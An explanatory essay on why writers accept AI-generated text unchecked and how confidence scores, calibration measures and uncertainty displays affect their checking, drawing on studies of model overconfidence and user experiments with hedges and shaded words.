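# Helping writers check AI text: confidence scores, marked AI passages and signs of cognitive load

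## Why writers accept AI text without checking it

AI writing tools draft, shorten and rewrite text on request. They run on large language models, programs that generate text one word or part of a word at a time, and their sentences read smoothly whether or not they are true. For example, a writer might ask for a paragraph on the history of a local railway station and get six claims, including the opening year, the architect's name and the date of a fire. Five are right, but the architect's name is wrong, and nothing in the wording sets it apart from the rest.

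To find the mistake, the writer has to verify the text, which means checking its statements against outside evidence, such as a county archive or a newspaper of the time. Rereading the paragraph is not enough. If the wrong name goes into the finished article, the writer has overrelied on the tool. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or does not deserve the user's trust. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu define appropriate reliance as accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, so here the writer would keep five claims and drop one. Throwing out the whole paragraph would also avoid the error, but it would discard five correct claims, which the review classes as under-reliance.

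These terms describe what people do, which can differ from what they feel. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust because the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects what people accept. A writer may distrust the tool and still paste in its paragraph ten minutes before a deadline. The same paper gives the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had invented.

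Writers accept AI text without checking it partly because of cognitive load, the demand that a task places on limited working memory. Someone writing a draft is already keeping in mind a plan, an unfinished sentence and the reader. To check a claim about an architect, they must also find a source and compare it with the text. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more than people can process, they may rely on the model's output without verifying it.

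Of the remedies designers have proposed for the writing interface, three recur. The first shows, with a number or colour, how likely a piece of AI text is to be right. The second marks the passages that a model wrote or influenced. The third detects cognitive overload from typing, reading pauses and revisions, and times a prompt accordingly. These proposals come from separate lines of research and respond to different things. A good confidence score might single out the architect's name, whereas a mark on AI text would cover all six claims, and a typing signal would give information about the writer but not about the station. Evidence for one proposal is therefore little evidence for the others.

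### The price of a check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice, whereas many researchers have attributed it to cognitive bias or badly judged trust. People can do the task themselves, verify the AI's output, or simply rely on it, and they tend to choose whichever option seems to give the best return on effort. They may weigh these options unconsciously.

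The paper sets this out in words. For a writer looking at a single claim, a simplified version fits on one line. Let p be the probability that the claim is wrong, L the loss if the error stays in, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

p × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a published mistake takes the writer 60 minutes of corrections and apologies, and that a check takes 5 minutes and always finds the error, which is optimistic. If one claim in six is wrong, the expected loss from not checking is 10 minutes per claim, so checking saves time. If only one in sixty is wrong, the expected loss falls to 1 minute, and checking takes more time than it saves.

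Checking one claim could plausibly take five minutes. For *HalluHard*, a test of how often models make unsupported claims, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked two postgraduates to annotate a little over 120 claims about research papers. The work took around ten hours, or roughly five minutes a claim, because the annotators first had to understand the papers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the true exit of a maze among four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people reached alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. When the AI gave only a suggestion, participants overrelied more in larger mazes, which were harder to check. Highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced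 overreliance in the largest mazes, because participants could easily see where the path ran through a wall, but it made no notable difference in the small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow than a highlighted path. In the studies that varied this effort, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to use. In another study, with 114 participants, a larger payment for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

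The payment result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that overreliance is a fixed defect of human thinking, because the participants' biases presumably stayed the same while the reward changed. But an answer is easy to check in a maze, where everything needed is on the screen and a path through a wall is plainly wrong. The architect's name is harder to check because nothing in the text would show that it was wrong.

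More recent work also suggests that the effort of checking matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 191 questions on which people received an AI's two leading answers as hints. It reports that hints helped when they drew attention to the relevant part of the material, and failed when verifying them took more effort than answering had taken in the first place. This was a qualitative reading of the items after the fact, so it supports the account but doesn't test it.

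Writers have to estimate p, and the text itself distorts their estimate. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of AI output as signs of accuracy, so polished prose lowers a writer's estimate of p without changing p itself.

Whether a writer has made a mistake in relying on AI depends on how reliance is judged. Passi and colleagues use Fok and Weld's distinction between judging it by outcome and judging it by strategy. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, relying on the AI is a sound strategy, even when the result is wrong. So a writer who skips a check that wouldn't have been worth the effort can overrely by outcome and still have acted sensibly. Urging writers to check more is therefore a weak remedy. An interface has a better chance if it changes one of the three quantities, for instance by pointing to claims where p is high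 or by putting the evidence close enough to make c small.

### What happens as errors become rarer

Dividing both sides of the inequality by p gives L > c / p, where c / p is the average time it takes to find one error by checking claims at random. If each check takes five minutes, finding an error takes an average of 30 minutes when one claim in six is wrong, and five hours when one in sixty is. As the model improves, each remaining error takes longer to find.

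Models make fewer factual errors than they used to. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, reported that in ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on, 12.9% of claims from the older GPT-4o were incorrect, compared with 4.5% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported factual error rates roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. OpenAI chose those prompts because models tend to fail on them, so the comparison shows the direction of change but not how often an ordinary user encounters an error.

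The best recent measurement for long documents comes from finance. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 public companies, using only official filings and related company material. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents. The documents directly contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

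The two sets of figures fit together because a memo holds many claims. If each of n claims had the same independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 averaged 63.2 claims per memo, of which 1.77% were contradicted. From these figures, the formula estimates that about 68% of memos contain at least one contradicted claim, but the measured share was 37%. Luo and colleagues warn against using the formula for prediction because errors may cluster. Codex's errors did cluster, with nearly two thirds of its memos containing no contradicted claims and the rest containing three on average. For the other three systems, the formula's estimates were only three to seven percentage points too high.

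Each of these memos has a more than one in three chance of containing an error, but any particular sentence has a less than one in fifty chance of being wrong. At five minutes a claim, fully checking a Codex memo of some 1,200 words and a small table would take more than five hours, and few people will do that.

Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions that the automatic checker had reported, so most of those errors are real. The number of errors the checker missed is less clear, because the paper's audit of claims labelled "verified" still has blank placeholders where the results belong. The true error rate may also be higher because the count excluded claims that the documents could neither confirm nor refute.

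Error rates also depend heavily on the subject. On deliberately difficult questions about law, medicine, research and code, Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of claims lacked proper support even for the strongest setup they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. They cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on well-documented topics. A writer who learns from easy topics that checking rarely finds errors will underestimate how often it would find them on hard topics.

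Obscure topics also raise c. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an audit of 20,092 claims in AI-written encyclopedia articles, found fewer than 2% of claims false at every level of obscurity. But the share it could confirm as true fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more obscure, because outside sources became scarce. A careful writer could spend an hour checking one of the unresolved claims and find no evidence for or against it.

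The cost-benefit account predicts that people check less when errors are rare, but none of these measurements recorded whether anyone checked. The closest evidence comes from surveys. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Participants reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in themselves. They named time pressure, a narrow view of their own job and unfamiliar subject matter among the obstacles to critical thinking, and they were more willing to rely on the AI in routine or low-stakes tasks. In the inequality, confidence in the AI corresponds to a low p, low stakes to a small L, and time pressure to a high c.

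However, the survey relies on self-reports, and its measure covers setting goals and refining prompts as well as verification. Lee and colleagues asked about visible acts of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of influence. Workers who rarely check may stay confident because they rarely find errors.

Self-reports may also overstate how much people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. Someone who looks up one claim in a hundred could truthfully say this. Awareness that AI makes mistakes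 is already widespread, so general reminders probably add little.

### Four outcomes for judging a feature

Several human decisions determine whether a cue on the screen leads to a more accurate document. Studies can measure whether users noticed the cue, checked the claim and rejected wrong text, and whether fewer errors remained in the finished document, but they often measure only one or two of these. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, sorts the experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance. It lists one experiment on nutrition advice under skepticism and reliance but not verification, so the participants may have rejected wrong advice because they looked something up or because they had become warier of all advice.

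Writers who notice a cue may still not check the text. In the earlier example, the writer stands to lose 60 minutes to an error, and a check takes 5 minutes. If a warning raises the writer's estimate of the chance of error from one in sixty to one in twenty, the expected loss is now 3 minutes. That is still less than the time the check takes, so even a writer who believes the warning has no good reason to act on it.

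People can also recognise an error and still behave much as they would have otherwise. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge, and the researchers planted errors in the judge's output. The experts agreed less with the planted errors than with correct output, and their agreement scores ranked a correct output above a planted error 77% of the time. Yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The 21% is not a failure in itself, because keeping one's own rating is often the right response to bad advice, but the revisions were notably weakly related to the experts' own doubts.

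Writers who check AI text can still overlook errors. A model may cite a real paper for something the paper does not contain, which Fan and colleagues describe as easy to miss without reading the full text. A writer who only opens the link and sees a plausible title may not notice the problem. Showing evidence beside an answer helps, but people can still accept wrong text. In one experiment that Passi and colleagues review, users who received relevant background information agreed with 47% of incorrect outputs, compared with 61% among users who did not.

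Rejecting a claim may not improve the document. The writer can replace the wrong architect with another wrong architect, or focus so much on one flagged sentence that they miss an unflagged error. Counting the remaining errors takes a lot of work because someone has to check every claim in the final text, but experiments with the editor InkSync did measure error rates in edited documents. The error count should be reported alongside the amount of correct material writers removed, because a writer could eliminate every error by deleting all the text.

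Losses at each step compound. Suppose, again only for illustration, that there are 100 false claims and a cue appears on 60 of them. Writers notice 48 of the cues (80%), check 24 of those claims (half), and reject the wrong text in about 17 of those checks (70%). About 83 errors remain, but a study that measured only whether writers saw the cues would report 80% success.

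## How a confidence score for generated text is computed

A writer deciding whether to look up the architect's name needs an estimate of p, the probability that the claim is wrong. A confidence score provides that estimate, but some tools use a similar display to show how closely a passage matches a source.

Software can compute the score from the probabilities a model assigns as it writes, ask the model how sure it is, or measure how well several attempts at the same question agree. These methods can give quite different results for the same text, so two editors could colour the same sentence differently even if both work correctly. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with internal probabilities in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Across individual questions, the average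 correlation was 0.135, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software picks one. Recording the chosen token's probability takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated it. Each chosen token's probability is usually stored as a natural logarithm, called a log probability.

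People read words, so an interface has to combine the tokens of each word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used this formula:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(mean log probability of the word's tokens)

Suppose the architect's surname consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, with a mean of −0.341. Since exp(−0.341) is about 0.71, the word's uncertainty is about 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The interface in that study gave each word a red background, darker for higher uncertainty, and let users set an uncertainty threshold below which the colour disappeared.

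Without averaging, long words would look doubtful just because they have more tokens. Multiplying the surname's three probabilities gives 0.36, which would make its uncertainty 0.64. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of average to a whole response.

These scores can't be computed unless the company running the model releases the token probabilities, and many commercial services don't. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4o and none from OpenAI's o3.

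A deeper problem is that the number only measures how likely a particular token is to come next, given the text so far. Probability can be spread across several tokens for reasons that have nothing to do with facts. Suppose the station did open in 1874. The model could start the sentence with "The", "Opened", "Trains", "In" or "Since" and still state the same fact. If each opening has a probability of 0.2, the first word gets an uncertainty of 0.8. Now suppose the model names the wrong architect, perhaps because that person designed most of the other stations on the line. Each token of the wrong name might have a probability of 0.97, for an uncertainty of 0.03. The display would colour the harmless opening word dark red and leave the false name almost plain.

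Token probability measures a model's uncertainty about wording. It reflects uncertainty about a fact only when that uncertainty appears as a choice between words, such as when two surnames are both likely at the same point in a sentence.

Training a model to follow instructions can weaken even that signal. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined up to 20 models with public weights and found that many of the instruction-trained ones put nearly all the probability on a single answer, so easy and hard questions received almost the same score. Michael and colleagues ran into another problem with models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was.

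### Confidence the model states

In a simpler method, the software sends the text to the model and requests a confidence rating from 0 to 100. This works with any model and takes one short extra request, or a few more tokens if the rating comes with the answer. Some versions request a phrase such as "somewhat high" instead of a number. Another version, P(True), has the model judge whether the answer is true and reads the probability of the token "true", which requires access to token probabilities.

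The model generates the confidence score as text, and it tends to use round numbers, as people do. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess how long a person would live and to state the chance that the guess was correct to within a given number of years. Multiples of five made up 91.4% of the confidence scores from the six ordinary chat models and 61.1% of those from the five models that reason before answering.

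Rounding does little harm by itself, but Müller and colleagues found that models also relied on a small set of mostly high ratings. In instruction-trained models, these ratings had no visible relationship to accuracy. If nearly every sentence is rated 95, a writer can't use the ratings to find the doubtful ones.

An interface could convert expressions of doubt already in a draft, such as "probably" or "it is likely that", into confidence scores with almost no extra computation, but the conversion is unstable across different kinds of task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used repeated sampling to estimate the internal confidence that usually accompanied each hedging phrase, then used that estimate to predict the confidence of new sentences. For GPT-5,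 the average error was 0.11 on the same kind of task and 0.26 on a different kind. "Probably" may therefore indicate a different level of confidence in a history paragraph than in a medical one. Readers also interpret hedges differently, so Yeh and colleagues represent a hedge as a range of probabilities.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that picks its tokens partly at random will answer the same question in different ways. The software can run the question ten times, for example, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use the share of answers in the largest group as the score. If seven of the ten answers name the same architect, the score is 0.7.

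Semantic entropy turns the whole spread of groups into a single number. With pᵢ as the probability of group i,

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For groups of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. Higher values mean less confidence and can exceed 1, so an interface has to convert them before showing a percentage. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and grouped them using a smaller model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another. Because they had access to token probabilities, they added up the probabilities of the responses in each group instead of counting the responses, as simpler versions do. They then approximated the entropy with an unweighted average over the groups.

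Grouping samples by meaning keeps differences in wording from affecting the score, since five ways of giving the same opening date all fall into one group. But generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more.

For questions with a definite answer, the extra computation seems to produce better scores. Müller and colleagues applied four methods to the same 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. Only agreement on the final answer produced scores that matched the actual share of correct answers well. Stated confidence, P(True) and a more elaborate calculation from token probabilities all did poorly.

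Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If its training data tied the wrong architect to the station, all ten samples may give the wrong name, and the score will be a perfect 1.0. A writer can also cause this kind of error by asking how the fire of 1911 changed the building when there was no fire that year, since all ten samples may give compatible accounts of it. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure for scores based on token probabilities and on the model's checks of its own claims. When given a false premise, the models reasoned confidently towards a wrong conclusion.

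### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual share of correct statements, so that of all claims with a score of 0.8, 80% are right. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort claims into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving bins with more claims more weight:

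ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a draft contains ten claims. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each group has half the claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

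The Brier score doesn't use bins. It compares each claim's confidence with the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

In the same draft, the four correct claims at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two correct claims at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The ten contributions total 2.25, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures. Giving every claim a confidence of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25.

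A tool can have a perfect ECE even if its scores are useless for finding errors. Six of the ten claims here are right, so a tool that gave every claim a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero. Müller and colleagues warn about this because instruction-trained models do tend to produce nearly constant scores. In this example, the Brier score does reflect the problem, getting slightly worse as it rises from 0.225 to 0.24.

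For this reason, many papers also report how well scores rank claims. *CALIBER* (2026), which sets out the standard measures, points out that ranking is a separate property. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, AUROC is 0.71 for the original scores and 0.5, no better than chance, for the constant ones.

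A writer with time for only one check needs scores that rank passages well. To decide whether any check is worth five minutes, the writer also needs the scores to be calibrated, because the inequality p × L > c uses the value of p directly.

The methods differ on both properties. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared them on three sets of short factual questions. For gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the ECE was:

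| Source of the score | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, averaged over the answer | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Number stated by the model | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Agreement was the best-calibrated method on all three datasets, though its error of 0.34 on SimpleQA, the hardest, is still large. Token probabilities, which take the least computation, had the highest AUROC of the three methods on NQ-Open and PopQA. They were therefore the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on those two datasets, even though their values were far too high.

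### Overconfidence in current models

In a preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The gap was much larger for some models and questions, and some models were underconfident. On logic problems from a law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86% and it was right 36% of the time, while on easy science questions o3's stated confidence was 83% and it was right 98% of the time.

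The same pattern appeared in the lifespan task, where the researchers could change the difficulty and keep everything else the same. When a guess had to fall within one year of the true age at death, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the actual probability of being right was under 10%. When it had to fall within 20 years, stated confidence averaged 81% and the actual probability was 92%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the actual probability did. A score that is too low on easy topics and too high on hard ones gives writers the least warning where mistakes are most common.

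Newer models vary widely in the quality of their confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Most models were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was somewhat below its accuracy in all four question categories.

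Sánchez (2026) found a similar contrast in a task closer to a writer's work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models answered 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence averaged 98.5, and 82.9% of the answers were right. Among the answers to which Claude Fable 5 gave a confidence of at least 90, the average confidence was 94.5, and 94.8% were right.

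The study is small, and a later audit found that its automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's stated and actual error rates may be smaller than reported. Still, the reported gap is large enough to change whether a writer should check the text. If an error would lose the writer 60 minutes, the stated error rate of 1.5% implies an expected loss of 0.9 minutes, too little to justify a five-minute check. The measured rate of 17.1% implies an expected loss of more than ten minutes, which is enough to justify it.

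Using a second model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models on spotting unsupported statements and found two from the GPT-6 family clearly more overconfident than the rest. On one type of error, gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. Among the other models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. A developer who corrects a tool's scores on news articles may therefore have to correct them again for legal memos.

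Confidence scores can be far too high and still rank items well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% on every problem. Yet it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished sentence.

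Higher stated confidence doesn't always mean that an answer is more likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that, on a narrow task, the stated confidence of five out of six leading models was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2, asked to name the author of a text, was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more. The model may have understated its confidence, although this group also includes answers with much higher ratings. Either way, a confidence threshold that suits one model and task can be badly wrong for another.

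Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns models into chat assistants. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after this training: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the average expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

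The same researchers showed that a model is more confident in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. They placed each possible answer to a question in either the model's turn or the user's, keeping the rest of the wording nearly identical. Placing the answer in the model's turn raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a phrase. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. This may seem surprising, because chat models are known for agreeing with their users.

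An editor could easily use this finding by sending a drafted sentence back in a new request, as if the writer had written it. In the experiments, presenting answers as the user's lowered the average ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Confidence was still too high, though. Only one of the four options in each question could be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and from about 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

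### From single answers to drafted prose

Nearly all of these results come from questions with one short answer. A draft is harder to score because one sentence can hold several claims. "Designed by a local architect, the station opened in 1874 and burned down in 1911" contains at least three claims, and one may be wrong while the others are right.

A single score for a passage has to combine the confidence scores of its claims. Suppose a paragraph has five claims with a confidence of 0.98 each and one with 0.4. The average is 0.88, which looks reassuring, but if the claims are independent, the probability that all six are right is only 0.36. Both numbers are correct but measure different things, and the writer can't tell from either one which claim to look up.

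One remedy is to score each claim separately. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list its claims, with a confidence for each, before it writes the final text. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can be used with commercial systems. It splits a finished response into small claims, scores each one, and then adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy. But splitting can also introduce errors. For example, a claim such as "it reopened two years later" can't be judged without the sentence that identifies "it".

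Repeated sampling becomes more complicated too, because drafts of the same paragraph won't all cover the same facts. Liu and Cohan score a sentence by the share of other drafts that do not contradict it. Suppose a sentence names the wrong architect. If nine of the ten other drafts never mention the architect and one repeats the wrong name, the sentence gets the highest possible score. A tool can instead count only drafts that support the claim, but then a true detail that the model seldom mentions gets a low score.

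*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared the two approaches on biographies written by five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores based on support had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15, while those based on the absence of contradiction had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.61. Drafts that don't mention a claim may explain part of that difference.

Claim-by-claim sampling also multiplies the computation required. The investment memos written by OpenAI's Codex averaged about 63 claims, so comparing each claim in one memo with ten further drafts would take about 630 comparisons. Müller and colleagues' favourable result for agreement doesn't show whether the extra computation would be worthwhile for prose. The responses in their study were long, averaging up to 2,403 tokens on the hardest set of questions, but the scores covered only the final answer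 in each response, not the sentences before it.

Much of a draft is neither true nor false, including advice ("Visitors should allow an hour"), opinion ("the finest station in the county") and tone. All three methods still give it a score. Token probability shows how predictable the phrase was, and agreement shows that the model keeps generating the same advice, which may be bad. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only objective questions and left subjective text as an open problem, because it has no agreed outcome against which to calibrate a score.

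A tool could leave opinions unscored, but it would first have to distinguish them from factual claims, which isn't always easy. "The station is the county's best-loved building" might be an opinion or a report of a poll result. If it is a poll result and the tool treats it as an opinion, the claim gets no score even if it is false.

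## What people do when they see a confidence score

A model's internal probabilities contain information about which of its answers are wrong, but people who see only the text get little of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's answers and explanations, without a confidence score, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini).

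Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording had more useful effects. People trusted an answer least when it opened with "I am not sure", more with "I am somewhat sure", and most with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant that chooses its opening according to its internal probability, by keeping only the ratings where the opening matched that probability. In those ratings, people's estimates followed the models' true accuracy more closely. This result covers only what people believed, since nobody in the simulation had to verify a claim or correct a text.

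### Scores for answers, steps and words

A displayed score should convey the same information more directly. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI. One question was whether spironolactone has US approval as an acne treatment. It does not, but the AI answered yes. Everyone read the same answers, pre-generated with GPT-4o mini, and half of them were wrong. Before answering, participants could open the links under the AI's answer or use a search panel beside it.

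The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Another saw a single percentage that the model generated for the whole answer, with a matching red bar. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw red shading behind individual words, based on token probabilities.

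| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 47.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 56.3% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 50.6% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 58.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

These figures are all estimates from statistical models. Those for wrong answers come from the paper's table of results by AI correctness. The paper's text gives the first of these as 51.7%, not 47.2%, which would halve the gap between the group with no scores and the group with shaded words.

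Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often even when it was wrong, although a warning should make them agree less. Agreement also rose on the questions that the AI got right, from 82.0% to 88.1% in the same table, so these participants seem to have become more accepting in general. Their losses on wrong answers offset their gains on right ones, and none of the three displays reliably changed accuracy.

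The diagram mainly reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. But they didn't agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking.

Two of the displays seem to have led people to check more often when the AI was wrong. In the diagram group, participants searched the web on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and on 16% when it was right. The group with a score for the whole answer reported a smaller difference, 51% against 40%. There was no reliable difference in the groups with no scores or with shaded words. Even with the two displays that seemed to help, people got no more questions right. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the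 questions wrong.

The bar and the diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, while their confidence in the AI's answers stayed about the same. This drop in self-confidence didn't come with better answers, though it could be healthy in someone who is often wrong.

The groups differed in scoring method and visual form as well as level of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this on the grounds that each level of detail has its own methods in practice. But a diagram of arguments for and against an answer might discourage searching even without percentages. Likewise, the word-level result may be due more to the use of token probabilities than to scoring individual words.

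### Experiments in which warnings helped

An earlier experiment with a very similar design had a better outcome. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and again half of them were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". This group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance.

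Most of the improvement was on questions that the AI got wrong. People answered 33.0% of those correctly when the AI didn't hedge and 47.8% when it hedged in the first person. On questions that the AI got right, the two groups did about equally well, so the hedges reduced overreliance without making people reject correct answers.

However, the researchers had placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to open a right answer as a wrong one, so people couldn't use it to tell where the errors were. The hedges seem to have worked as a general reminder that answers could be wrong. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, more often than people who never saw a hedge.

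General wariness is useful when half of the answers are wrong. If people reacted the same way to a tool that gave one wrong answer in sixty, they would catch about 15 more of every 100 wrong answers. That is one extra error caught in roughly 400 answers, and they would have to read about 200 hedges to catch it. They might also stop using the tool, since first-person hedges lowered participants' stated willingness to use the system.

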